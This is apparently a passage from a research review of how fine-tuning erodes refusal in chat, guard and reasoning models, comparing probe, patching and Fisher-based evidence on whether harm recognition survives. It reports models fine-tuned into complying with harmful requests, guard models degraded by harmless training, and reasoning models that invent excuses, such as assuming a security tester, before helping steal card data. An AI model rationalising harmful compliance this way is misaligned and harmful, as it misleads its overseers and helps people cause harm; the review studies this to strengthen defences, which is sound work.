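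After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the frozen probes had AUROCs of 0.750 to 0.995 across 72 combinations of model, depth and training run, and they beat the word classifier in 67 of these. Harmful prompts therefore still mostly scored higher than benign ones along the original direction, even though the models had almost entirely stopped refusing.

The upper end of that range overstates how well the probes work, because the team fitted each probe on the same 400 prompts that they then ran through the fine-tuned model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the frozen probe scored up to 0.997 after the attack, higher than the 0.973 that probes reached on unfamiliar prompts in the undamaged model. When the team repeated the Llama test with separate prompts for fitting and testing, the frozen probe's AUROC was 0.824 to 0.942. The low end is barely above the word classifier's 0.813.

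The probe's original cut-off did much worse. In 49 of the 72 cases, it was right at most 60% of the time on equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, where guessing would be right half the time. Its accuracy was lower when the scores had moved farther between the original and the fine-tuned model (rank correlation −0.80). In another test with 200 harmful and 100 benign prompts, several probes were right about a third of the time, as a probe that flags nothing would be. The harmful prompts' scores had moved to the harmless side of the cut-off, as in a threshold shift.

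If this were only a threshold shift, a new cut-off would restore the old accuracy. The team set one that flagged 5% of a sample of benign prompts, so a developer could do the same without harmful examples. The new cut-off helped in many cases but not all. On the separate Llama prompts, the average accuracy across the harmful and benign groups rose from 60% to 71%. Some of the overlap between the groups must therefore be new, at least along the direction the frozen probe uses.

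The results by layer look similar to those of Leong and colleagues. This table shows the share of 200 harmful and 100 benign prompts that the frozen probe classified correctly with the new cut-off, after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. The ranges cover three training runs.

| Layer (of 32) | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.81–0.89 | 0.96–0.97 |
| 14 | 0.79–0.87 | 0.88–0.91 |
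| 19 | 0.69–0.77 | 0.72–0.75 |
| 24 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.63–0.70 |

If the cut-off flags about 5% of benign prompts, as intended, the OLMo probe caught about 97% of harmful prompts at layer 9 but only about half at layer 24. In these newer models, as in Llama-2, harmful training seems to disturb the original harm direction most in the upper half of the network. The decline is gentler than the one in 2024, and the upper-layer probes still ranked prompts better than chance.

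The result that fits the execution-failure account least well comes from models that nobody had attacked. For three of the six models, the team also tested the base version, which has learned to predict text but has had no safety training. They gave these base models the same prompts in the same chat template and trained new probes on their activations. The AUROCs were 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the safety-trained versions. Safety training raised the AUROC by only 0.026 to 0.043 in each pair.

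A model can separate harmful from harmless prompts without having learned to refuse. The team concludes that the separability remaining after harmful fine-tuning is a property of the pretrained model. The remaining AUROC is therefore poor evidence that any effect of safety training survived. If safety training teaches a model to treat some subjects as grounds for refusal, harmful fine-tuning could undo that and barely change the AUROC.

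A supporter of the execution-failure account could reply that the account predicts this. On that account, the model learned from ordinary text which requests are harmful, safety training connected that knowledge to refusal, and harmful fine-tuning then broke the connection. The probe results fit both accounts equally well, so they aren't evidence for one over the other.

### What clean activations restore

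The team also used activation patching to test whether the fine-tuned models could still refuse. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and, at one layer, replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the original's for every token of the prompt and each new token of the answer. The later layers still used their fine-tuned parameters.

Patching at a deep enough layer restored refusal almost completely. In Llama-3.1-8B after 100 harmful examples, patching at layers 6 or 9 restored at most 1% of refusals, and patching at layer 12 at most 5%. At layer 15 the rate jumped to between 77% and 91%, and at layer 18 it was within a few points of the original model's. The other models showed a similar jump, roughly halfway up the network in three, about two-thirds of the way up in Qwen2.5-14B, and about four-fifths in Yi-1.5-9B. As a control, the team inserted clean activations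 from an unrelated benign prompt, which restored almost no refusals. The inserted activations must therefore carry something that the original model computes from harmful prompts.

In the original Llama, a probe at layer 9 separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.958. Yet when the original's complete activations at that layer are patched into the fine-tuned model, it still complies. An intact early harm signal is evidently not enough for refusal. Something the fine-tuned layers do afterwards, mostly between layers 12 and 15, prevents it. Chua and colleagues found the harm and refusal directions closest together at around layer 12 of the same model, so this may be where harm recognition normally turns into refusal.

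That favours the execution-failure account, but the altered layers keep changing the activations after a shallow patch, and they may distort the harm signal as well as fail to act on it. Probing layer 15 after a patch at layer 9 would help show whether they do.

The successful deep patches are easy to over-interpret because they replace everything in the activations, so by layer 15 they may restore a refusal signal that the original model had already formed. To narrow this down, the team added back only the main direction in which the original and fine-tuned activations differed. In OLMo-2-13B, this recovered 89% of the full patch's effect at one layer and all of it at another. In Llama and Yi, it recovered between nothing and 39%, so a single direction doesn't contain most of what the full patch restores in those two models.

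Restoring the original refusal direction worked poorly too. In Llama, the best setting brought refusals back to only 37%. In Qwen, one setting restored 98% of refusals, but the model also refused 66% of plainly benign prompts, so it had hardly regained its ability to tell harmful prompts from benign ones.

The step also moved deeper into the network with more training. In every model, clean activations had to be inserted deeper after 100 examples than after the smallest number that removed refusals. In Llama, the step was at about three-eighths of the network's depth after five examples and just over half after 100. Results from studies that use different numbers of examples may therefore reflect different amounts of damage.

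### A harm direction that turns by 54 degrees

In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, a study of models that write code, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) measured whether a refitted probe would find more harm than a frozen one, which none of these probes tested. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B on 300 harmful examples. The models carried out between 8% and 31% of harmful cybersecurity requests before fine-tuning and at least 97% afterwards.

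They trained separate probes on the original and fine-tuned models, using the last prompt token of 300 harmful and 300 benign cybersecurity requests. AUROC was nearly the same for the two versions across the layers. It stayed above 0.97 in the late layers of all three fine-tuned models, where the frozen probe had deteriorated most in the other two studies. This suggests that the harm signal in the upper layers moved rather than vanished, though the studies used different prompts and different amounts of training. The 0.97 is also hard to judge without a word-classifier baseline like the one in the six-model study.

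Tian and colleagues trained each probe on its own model, so they conclude only that harm remains decodable, not that the original safety mechanism is unchanged. Their other measurement suggests that a good deal changed. They used 48 harmful and 48 benign requests to compute the harmfulness direction in five models, including two more with about 7 billion parameters, before and after two passes of fine-tuning on the harmful examples. The direction turned by 54.4° on average, and by 69° and 72° in the two Llama models.

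A probe can stay almost perfect while the direction turns this far, because refitting lets it follow the turn. The arithmetic also shows why the angle alone says so little. Write $\delta$ for the difference between the average harmful and the average benign activations in the original model. After fine-tuning, that difference becomes

$$\delta' = a\,\delta + u$$

where $a$ is the share of the old difference that remains and $u$ is a new difference at right angles to it. The angle $\theta$ between $\delta$ and $\delta'$ satisfies

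$$\tan\theta = \frac{\lVert u\rVert}{a\,\lVert\delta\rVert}$$

The tangent of 54.4° is about 1.4, and very different changes can produce it. Fine-tuning might remove nothing, so that $a = 1$, but add a new difference 1.4 times as long as the old one. A frozen probe would then separate harmful from benign prompts as well as before, provided that the spread within each group stays the same along the probe's direction. Alternatively, the difference might keep its length but rotate, leaving only 58% of it along the old direction. If the scores are bell-shaped, a frozen probe would then have an AUROC of about 0.86 when a refitted probe has one of 0.97.

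The first case is plausible. Fine-tuning can change the direction of the difference between harmful and benign prompts only if it moves the two groups differently, and Leong and colleagues had found that explicit-harm training moved harmful prompts much farther than harmless ones. The new difference might represent something like readiness to carry out a harmful request, which played little role in the original model.

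Two of the studies used Llama-3.1-8B, which allows a rough check. If the model's harm direction had only rotated by 69°, a refitted AUROC of 0.97 would imply a frozen AUROC of about 0.75. The six-model study measured at least 0.824 on the same model, even with fresh prompts. The comparison is loose because the code-model study trained for longer and on more examples, but it suggests that fine-tuning adds to the old harm signal as well as rotating it.

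A turn of 54° is much larger than the 17° to 35° that Tsatsos measured in ordinary chat and reasoning models. But 48 requests of each kind is a small sample for estimating a direction in thousands of dimensions, so the exact angles are not very reliable.

Studies of the refusal direction give another reason for caution, because the angle a direction turns through during fine-tuning is evidently a poor measure of lost safety. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked the refusal direction through ordinary instruction training in three models. It drifted steadily, with the largest change early on. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compared the refusal direction in fine-tuned models with the one in the safety-trained models they came from. Among models derived from a 1-billion-parameter Llama, the cosine between the two directions ranged from 0.18 (an angle of about 80°) to 1.00. The cosine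 was only weakly related to how much the fine-tuned models had deteriorated on a four-part test, and some deteriorated even though the direction had barely turned. Harm directions may behave differently from refusal directions.

In each model, Tian and colleagues also picked out about 1,500 to 4,500 individual neurons whose activity strongly indicated harm. Harmful fine-tuning lowered the activity of 43.7% to 55.2% of them. Tian and colleagues describe this as extensive suppression, but I don't think it is evidence of suppression, because if training raised or lowered each neuron's activity at random, about half would fall.

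### Whether a moved signal is still recognition

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes the effect of harmful fine-tuning on the model's harm judgement as minimal. The later studies support this in that harmful requests still mostly rank above harmless ones, but they don't show that the signal stays in the same place. This could be a problem for Latent Guard, the cluster-based detector that Zhao and colleagues describe as robust to such training. If scores move as far as they did in the six-model study, clusters from the original model could easily misplace requests. Clusters from the fine-tuned model should work better, but the developer would have to recompute them after every round of training.

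Zhao and colleagues measured the signal at the last token of the request, while the other three studies probed the end of the prompt. This could explain part of the disagreement, because the signal may move less at the earlier token. It also makes the AUROCs that stayed high more impressive. If the end of the prompt carried only refusal, the frozen probe should have failed when refusals fell to almost nothing, but for the most part it still ranked prompts well.

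A harm signal that has moved can arguably still count as intact recognition, because directions in a network are arbitrary and any training turns them, including ordinary chat training. A chat model's harm direction lies 35° from that of its base model, and nobody takes this as evidence that the chat model fails to recognise harm. On this view, a model recognises harm if it can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and refitted probes show that it can, with an AUROC above 0.97. A frozen probe fails because it was fitted to the old direction.

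This side can also point to failures that a shift in the harm signal doesn't explain. Identity shifting removed refusals but left the frozen probe's results unchanged, and inserting clean activations into Llama's early layers didn't bring refusals back. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on harmful code, then examined 32 requests for which the model had at least a 90% chance of opening with a refusal. For 22 of them, it began to refuse and then wrote the harmful content anyway.

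The way the damage spreads across topics also fits execution failure. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on three sets of 300 harmful examples, two about code and one on general subjects. The model refused harmful coding requests least often after training on the general set, fulfilling 92% to 98% of them. If fine-tuning corrupted the model's recognition of particular harms, the code examples should have weakened those refusals most. Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal direction is more uniform across topics, so damage to it would spread in this way.

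The opposing argument is that a new probe can detect a harm signal that the model itself can't use. Researchers fit the probe with labelled examples, but the model can't refit itself this way. Its later layers respond to particular patterns in the activations, and if the harm signal no longer has the pattern that triggers refusal, it won't lead those layers to produce one.

The deep patches support this argument. In the fine-tuned Llama, the layers above 15 could still produce refusals when they received the original model's activations. They otherwise failed to refuse because the layers below passed them different activations. If recognition requires only a high refitted AUROC, a base model with no safety training recognises harm nearly as well as a safety-trained one, and it is hard to imagine any fine-tuning, short of wrecking the model, that would count as corrupting recognition.

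I find the catalogue argument persuasive as an objection to the word "intact", but it proves less than it seems to. Fine-tuning also changes the later layers, so the harm signal and the layers that use it can change together, as presumably happens when developers train a base model into a chat model that refuses well. A frozen probe is therefore only a stand-in for those later layers, and it may miss a harm signal that they can still use. The deep patches also restore any refusal signal that has already formed, so they don't isolate the harm signal.

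Results from Tian and colleagues' defence hint that the turn in the harm direction and the loss of refusal are connected. During harmful fine-tuning, the defence also trains the model to keep its original first-word probabilities and to write out full refusals on eight fixed harmful prompts. It makes no use of the harm direction, yet the average turn fell from 54.4° to 20.4°, and average harmful compliance fell from 95% to 23%. But a defence that keeps a model close to its original behaviour might reduce every kind of internal change, including those unrelated to refusal.

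These results rule out the simplest account of corrupted recognition, in which 100 to 300 harmful examples erase the model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests. The distinction might still survive in a form that no longer leads to refusal. To test this, researchers could move a fine-tuned model's harm signal back to its original direction without adding any refusal signal. If the model then refused harmful requests and still answered harmless ones, the shift in the harm signal during fine-tuning would have been part of the damage. If it kept complying with harmful requests, the fault would be in the layers that turn recognition into refusal, as the shallow patches in Llama already suggest.

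## Fine-tuning on harmless data

A company that fine-tunes a chat model to answer its customers' questions usually doesn't want to make it less safe, but the model can stop refusing harmful requests even if all the training examples are harmless. Training on harmless reasoning problems can have the same effect. Fine-tuning on harmful examples trains a model to treat dangerous requests like ordinary ones, so it would not be surprising if this changed the model's recognition of harm. If harmless examples also damage recognition, even though they contain no dangerous requests, the damage is a side effect and recognition must be fairly fragile.

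Fine-tuning on harmless data can reduce safety, though the size of the loss varies a lot. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), three chat models scored 0.20 to 0.30 on StrongREJECT after one pass of training on Dolly. To explain why harmless data affects safety, *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proposes that even if early updates avoid the few parameter directions that matter for safety, the curvature of the training loss steers later updates towards them.

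### Guard models trained on ordinary instructions

Guard models are language models that classify text as harmful or harmless, usually to screen messages before they reach another model. Because classification is their only task, a loss of recognition should be easy to notice. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the guard models Granite Guardian (IBM, 2 billion parameters), LlamaGuard-3 (Meta, 8 billion) and WildGuard (7 billion) on 2,000 Alpaca examples, training only a small set of added parameters.

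To measure the harm signal, they read the final layer's activations at the last token of 40 harmful and 40 benign prompts. Because of repeats, the set held only 38 different harmful prompts and 20 different benign ones. The simplest measure is the distance between classes, which runs from the average harmful activation, $\mu_h$, to the average benign one, $\mu_b$. The Fisher score divides that distance by the spread of the two groups:

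$$\text{FS} = \frac{\lVert \mu_h - \mu_b \rVert}{\sigma_h + \sigma_b}$$

Here $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_b$ are the typical distances of a prompt's activations from the average of its own group.

The third measure, CKA (centred kernel alignment), compares the fine-tuned model with the original. For each model, it uses a table $K$ of how similar every prompt's activations are to every other prompt's, after subtracting the averages. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables:

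$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle K_{\text{new}},\, K_{\text{old}}\rangle}{\lVert K_{\text{new}}\rVert\,\lVert K_{\text{old}}\rVert}$$

It equals 1 if the prompts keep the same arrangement relative to one another, even if the whole arrangement has rotated. Like a refitted probe, the three measures do not depend on the original harm direction, so they would stay high if the harm signal had only rotated.

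| Model | Refusals | Fisher score | Distance between classes | CKA with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% → 0% | 0.68 → 0.00 | 12.19 → 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 5% → 15% | 0.62 → 0.47 | 12.34 → 9.97 | 0.83 |
| WildGuard | 35% → 5% | 0.97 → 1.01 | 11.03 → 7.94 | 0.83 |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on harmless data destroyed Granite Guardian's boundary between harmful and benign inputs and partly eroded LlamaGuard-3's. They explain the difference with a "specialization hypothesis", which holds that guard models concentrate harm recognition in a few directions, and that this is efficient but makes that recognition easy to destroy.

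### Problems with the guard-model result

The refusal rates come from searching for keywords in the answers to 20 harmful prompts. Granite Guardian went from 17 refusals to none, which is too large a change to be due to chance. LlamaGuard-3 went from one refusal to three, so by this measure training on harmless data made it slightly safer.

Keyword scoring works poorly for guard models because they are not meant to write refusals. *Llama Guard* (2023) describes a model that classifies text into categories and gives a binary decision, and *Granite Guardian* (2024) warns users to use only a scoring mode that outputs "Yes" or "No". A correct verdict of "unsafe" may contain none of the refusal keywords. That probably explains why 90% of the original LlamaGuard-3's outputs counted as "ambiguous", meaning neither a refusal nor harmful help. Hossain and colleagues treat Granite Guardian's 100% ambiguous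 rate as a sign of collapse, but LlamaGuard-3's rate was nearly as high before they fine-tuned it.

The internal measures don't share this problem, but a loss of harm recognition alone can't explain Granite Guardian's zeros. A model that could no longer recognize harm would still represent a request for a drug recipe and a factual question differently because they use different words, so the averages of the two groups would differ at least a little. CKA would also stay above 0.1, even if fine-tuning had scattered the 64 prompts in the CKA sample at random, leaving each equally far from all the others.

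All three measures fall to zero if the model produces the same activations for every prompt. Such a model can't distinguish any prompts from each other, including harmful from harmless ones. I think this is the most likely explanation for the result, whether the cause was severe general damage or a numerical fault. It would also fit the outputs, which Hossain and colleagues describe as off-topic and incoherent. They report no scores for general ability. A Fisher score for two harmless topics, such as cooking and history, would have been an easy way to check this.

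LlamaGuard-3's partial decline in Fisher score, from 0.62 to 0.47, may not matter much for recognition. The Fisher score divides the distance between the average harmful and benign activations by their spread across all dimensions, while a probe is affected only by the spread along its own direction. If each group's spread is even across 25 directions, a Fisher score of 0.47 puts the averages 4.7 standard deviations apart along the line between them. If the probe's scores are also normally distributed, that gives an AUROC above 0.999. Real activations won't fit these assumptions exactly, but harmful and benign prompts could still be almost perfectly separable after the decline.

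WildGuard lost most of its keyword refusals while its Fisher score rose slightly. Hossain and colleagues attribute this to disruption of the decision function "above" the harm signal, a form of execution failure. But they measured the signal at the final layer, which has little above it except the output matrix that turns activations into words, and their training didn't change that matrix. More likely, the activations changed in a way that the Fisher score doesn't capture. The cosine between WildGuard's old and new activations was only 0.30, so the output matrix may no longer have been able to turn the new activations into a refusal.

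The training data also matters. The guards were learning to answer general instructions, not to classify harm. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small guard model on 1,000 labelled safety cases, each rewritten in several formats. Its F1 score, which combines missed harm and false alarms, fell by only 0.35 points on average on standard classification tests. This shows that fine-tuning a guard on its own task need not do much damage, though the result does not concern harmless data.

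Hossain and colleagues also tested a defence that penalises movement of the activations along 32 directions they associate with safety. With the penalty, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the harmful prompts after training and had a Fisher score of 0.55. Protecting the harm signal may have protected the refusals, but the penalty would also guard against general damage because it ties activations to their old values. They also measured the signal on the same prompts they had used for the penalty.

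### Chat models that stop refusing after 100 examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about chat models. They propose that harmless training leaves the representation of harm in place and disrupts the late-layer route from that representation to refusal. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each in its standard chat version and in two versions with additional safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. Both additionally trained versions of each model gave unsafe answers to 0% of harmful test prompts.

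Fine-tuning all the parameters on 100 Alpaca examples raised that figure to between 60% and 86% in Llama and between 68% and 72% in Qwen. Llama also lost 14 to 16 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Qwen lost only 3 to 5 points but became almost as unsafe, so it is the better example of a loss specific to safety.

One existing explanation is that the damage comes from a few outlying examples whose gradients (the parameter changes that training on them would make) conflict with safety. To test this, Guo and colleagues used two published methods to rank Alpaca examples by this conflict, then trained Llama on the 100 with the least conflict. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that the model then answered unsafely.

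| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | 100 random examples | Least conflict, first method | Least conflict, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 safety examples added | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 safety examples added | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Choosing low-conflict examples usually helped, by up to 29 points, but more than half the answers were still unsafe. Conflict therefore affects how much safety a model loses, but the loss does not depend on a few bad examples.

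The choice of harmless examples can greatly affect how much fine-tuning weakens safety. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ranked harmless examples by how far their answers would push a model towards compliance. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,000 Dolly examples at a time, training only added parameters. The model gave harmful answers to 91% of test prompts after training on the most compliance-inducing examples, 37% after random examples and 2% after the least compliance-inducing ones, compared with 13% before fine-tuning. This suggests that harmless data weakens safety mostly by teaching the model a general habit of complying.

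### What Fisher information measures

Guo and colleagues base their account of the late-layer route on Fisher information, which is not the same thing as the Fisher score. The score compares activations, while Fisher information measures how sensitive a model's answers are to changes in its parameters. For each harmful prompt, they took a refusal as the target answer and computed the gradient $g_i$ of its log probability with respect to one block of parameters. Averaging over $N$ prompts gives

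$$\hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^\top, \qquad \lambda_{\max} = \max_{\lVert v\rVert = 1} v^\top \hat F v$$

$\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpness of the block. A small step of length $\alpha$ in the most sensitive direction changes the model's answers by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}\alpha^2$. A small update can therefore disrupt refusal where sharpness is high.

Sensitivity was more concentrated for refusals than for answers to science questions. The largest direction in each block accounted for 49% of the sensitivity in the top 64 directions for refusals, compared with 27% for science answers. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, sharpness rose 11.2-fold for refusals in one component of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science answers.

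These numbers may measure refusal more than harm. Refusals tend to open with similar words, while science answers vary, so the gradients for refusals would naturally point in similar directions. Sharpness also depends on how likely the target answer is. The gradient is close to zero when a model is nearly certain to refuse, and it grows as refusal becomes less likely. Sharpness in the last layer could therefore have risen because the model refused less, rather than the other way around, but this doesn't explain why sharpness kept falling in the middle layers.

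Guo and colleagues also translated each layer's activations into scores for refusing and agreeing words. After fine-tuning, the score for refusing words on harmful prompts still rose through the later layers, but the score for agreeing words rose earlier and went higher. This is good evidence that some refusal signal survives, but only indirect evidence about whether the model still recognizes harm, especially since they did not run the same test on harmless prompts.

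Their patching result is weak evidence of where in the network the fault arose. Replacing the final layer's activations with those of the safe model restored 96.9% of the gap between the refusing and agreeing scores. But those activations almost directly determine the next word, so the patch would work wherever the fault had arisen.

The ease of repair is stronger evidence that the model still recognizes harm. After training on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0%. Starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut unsafe answers from 86% to 35% in one version of Llama and from 60% to 2% in another, without further training. Guo and colleagues argue that a fixed phrase adds no knowledge of harm, so the model must still have that knowledge. However, a model that starts with an apology may continue with a refusal whatever the request.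 Starting answers to harmless requests with the same phrase would show whether the model refuses those too.

### Direct readings of harm after harmless training

Zhang and colleagues measured the harm signal more directly. They took Llama-3-8B's activations at the last input token of harmful prompts, before and after harmless fine-tuning, and projected them onto a harmfulness direction and a compliance direction. The harmfulness projection moved slightly towards the harmless side, while the compliance projection moved much further. Harmful and harmless prompts also remained separate in plots of the activations. The researchers conclude that the model still recognised harm but had become more compliant.

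I think that is probably right, but plots are a weak test of separation when the harmless prompts come from Alpaca, because their wording alone distinguishes them from the harmful prompts. The sizes of the two movements are also hard to compare, because they lie along different directions that may have different scales.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* includes a control experiment with better-matched prompts. The team applied its frozen harm probe to a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned on harmless data. Resetting the probe's cut-off had helped after harmful training, but here it lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 6.3 points at all four depths, so harmless training had probably not shifted the probe's scores much.

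Fine-tuning on harmless data makes the refusal direction drift. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, penalizing changes in activations along that direction reduced the loss of safety, so the drift probably contributes to that loss. But a direction measured at the final token may reflect both the model's recognition of harm and its refusal.

### Whether guard and chat models really differ

The guard and chat studies used different systems and measured different things.

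| | Hossain and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | three guard models | two chat models, three versions each |
| Harmless data | 2,000 Alpaca examples | 100 to 5,000 Alpaca or Dolly examples |
| Parameters trained | a small added set | usually all |
| Activations read | last prompt token, mainly the final layer | where the answer begins, every layer |
| Comparison | harmful with benign prompts | refusing with agreeing words |
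| Concentration | share of activation change within 32 "safety" directions | share of refusal sensitivity in the top direction |

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In two of the three guard models, harmful and benign prompts stayed apart after fine-tuning, much as expected from the account of chat models. Only the Granite Guardian result contradicts that account, and the model's training was mild. When Guo and colleagues trained only added parameters on 100 examples, standard Llama gave unsafe answers to 2.4% of harmful prompts, and training on 5,000 examples raised this only to 44.8%. Hossain and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower and about 190 updates, compared with roughly 780 in the 5,000-example run, so either Granite Guardian is extremely fragile or something else went wrong.

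Chat and guard models could still differ. A chat model can recognize harm and still fail to refuse, whereas a guard model's output is supposed to be its judgement of harm, so recognition and response are less separate. But the specialization hypothesis also requires guard models to represent that judgement in fewer directions than chat models do, and neither study made that comparison. The 32 directions in the guard study include ordinary variation among prompts, and the chat study measured sensitivity to parameter changes rather than how activations are arranged.

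LlamaGuard-3 and the standard chat version of Llama-3.1-8B would make a good test pair because they share a base model. Researchers could first count how many directions they must remove from each model's activations before a refitted probe can no longer detect harm. They could then fine-tune both models on the same harmless examples, updating the same parameters, and fit new probes on harmful and harmless prompts with similar wording. They should also collect the guard's verdicts in its normal format and use a second probe to check whether each model can still distinguish harmless topics from one another. If the guard's harm signal starts out more concentrated than the chat model's and then disappears while harmless topics stay distinct, the specialization hypothesis is probably right. If both distinctions disappear, the damage is general. If the probes still detect harm but the verdicts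 are wrong, the guard has failed in much the same way as the chat models.

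## What models say and write about harm when they comply

What a model writes can also be evidence that it recognizes harm. Researchers can ask a model whether a request is harmful, and a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, may mention the harm without being asked. Developers train reasoning models largely on mathematics and code, and this training can undo refusals, as harmless fine-tuning does in ordinary chat models. But when a reasoning model complies with a harmful request, researchers can read what it wrote before complying.

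### Reasoning models that make excuses for the user

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 313 plainly harmful requests from StrongREJECT. The reasoning models gave harmful answers 60% to 95% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the models they were built from. An answer needed only one useful detail to count as harmful.

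In their reasoning, the models often made up excuses for openly harmful requests. When asked for a strategy to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, the reasoning model s1.1-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on 1,000 worked problems, wrote that the request was problematic. It then suggested that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, and helped. Other excuses were that the request was for a story, educational or hypothetical, or that the law might allow an exception. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. They found none of its typical phrases in the training data for s1.1.

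GPT-5 identified the self-jailbreaking sentences, and its labels closely matched human labels on 250 examples. Depending on the model, between 20% and 60% of harmful answers followed at least one such sentence, and the rest came without any excuse.

The models seemed to recognize that the requests were harmful. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, they also wrote in their reasoning that the request was harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach added a question about whether the request was safe or unsafe, the models answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time.

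Both figures are weaker evidence than they seem. GPT-5's instructions defined self-jailbreaking as excusing a request that the model clearly understands to be harmful, so the 85% partly follows from the definition. The classification test contained only harmful requests, so a model that answered "unsafe" every time would have scored 100%.

### Harm that the model argues down

Yong and Bach also measured how the excuses affected s1.1-7B's internal activations. They extracted a direction for perceived harm from the original Qwen model by having it classify requests under instructions to see everything as harmful or everything as harmless. They derived a compliance direction from instructions to always help or always refuse. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

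A study of self-jailbreaking compared the model's activations before and after a self-jailbreaking sentence in 102 hand-labelled cases. The model then rewrote each sentence until GPT-5 no longer counted it as self-jailbreaking, leaving the earlier reasoning unchanged. The original sentences lowered perceived harm by 2.9 on average and raised compliance by 3.1, while the rewritten ones changed either score by at most 0.2. Assuming that the user meant well lowered perceived harm the most, by 4.1, and speculating about legal exceptions lowered it the least, by 1.9.

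This makes self-jailbreaking a mixed case. The model recognises the harm at first, as the execution-failure account holds. But by the time it answers, the harm signal has fallen, as the recognition-corruption account would predict, and the model's own text caused the fall.

*HarmThoughts* (2026), a collection of labelled reasoning, separates sentences that invent a harmless user from sentences that recast the task itself as harmless. What changes in the model's assessment of harm may depend on which kind it writes. For example, a model that writes that the user is a security tester may still represent card theft as harmful, but assess this particular request differently because of the detail it invented.

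The drop in perceived harm may partly reflect the latest sentence rather than a new judgement of the request. Yong and Bach read the activations at the last token of each sentence, and a sentence about a student or a story is harmless in itself. Ball and colleagues' readings may similarly have reflected the innocent task at the end of a jailbreak. Stopping the reasoning after an excuse and asking the model to judge the original request would help distinguish the two explanations.

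The initial level of perceived harm is even less certain than the drop. Before s1.1-7B began reasoning, the StrongREJECT requests appeared safe when Yong and Bach computed the perceived-harm direction from activations during the model's answers, but clearly unsafe when they computed it from the prompts. In the example they plot, perceived harm fell at the excuses with either direction. The claim that the model recognises the harm at first therefore rests mainly on what it writes.

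Adding the perceived-harm direction right after an excuse brought refusals back, which fits the idea that the excuse had removed something the model needed in order to refuse. But subtracting the compliance direction also brought them back, so the result doesn't show which of the two changes mattered.

Excuses alone are apparently not enough to make a model comply. When Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with 50 examples of safety reasoning added to its data, its rate of harmful answers fell from 80.2% to 4.9%. In about 37% of its safe responses, the model still made excuses for complying in its reasoning (self-jailbreaking) but then refused. Its compliance score was also lower than before retraining.

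### A refusal signal that drops at the last moment

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, found a later failure, near the end of a model's reasoning. They trained a probe to tell refusals of AdvBench requests from ordinary chat answers, then applied it at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In reasoning models with poor safety records, the refusal score rose during the reasoning and levelled off at about the same height as in safer models. It then fell sharply at the last few tokens, which close the reasoning and introduce the answer. The paper calls this fall the refusal cliff, and safer models showed little or no cliff.

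They interpret the high plateau as a sign that the model recognises the harm. If they are right, the cliff is more purely a failure of execution than self-jailbreaking is, because the signal lasts throughout the reasoning and disappears only when the model has to act on it.

However, the probe's examples of refusal all came from harmful requests and its other examples came from ordinary chats, so a high score halfway through the reasoning could also reflect a dangerous topic. The sharp drop in score at the closing tokens is harder to attribute to wording, because those tokens are nearly the same in every response and the safer models' scores don't drop there.

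Yin and colleagues traced the sharp drop in the refusal score to a small number of attention heads. Disabling 3% of these heads cut the rate of harmful answers to below 10%. Their main tests used only harmful requests, so they don't show whether the altered models also refused more harmless ones.

Both studies include versions of Qwen-7B and Llama-8B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, so excuses and cliffs occur in the same models. If an excuse makes a model more compliant, the refusal score should dip at the excuse as well as at the end. The published curves may not show such dips, because they put responses of different lengths on a common scale and the excuses come at different points. Many harmful answers also have no excuse before them. Cutting the reasoning short made the cliff smaller and refusals more common, so something in the reasoning seems to contribute to the cliff.

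### Whether the reasoning decides anything

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) question whether a model's reasoning much influences its answer. They studied four open reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B). A probe on the activations at the first token of the reasoning predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. The token itself was a far worse predictor.

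They also cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and sampled eight answers from the same fragment. The answers mostly agreed on whether to refuse, with a disagreement score below 0.2, compared with 0.875 for coin flips.

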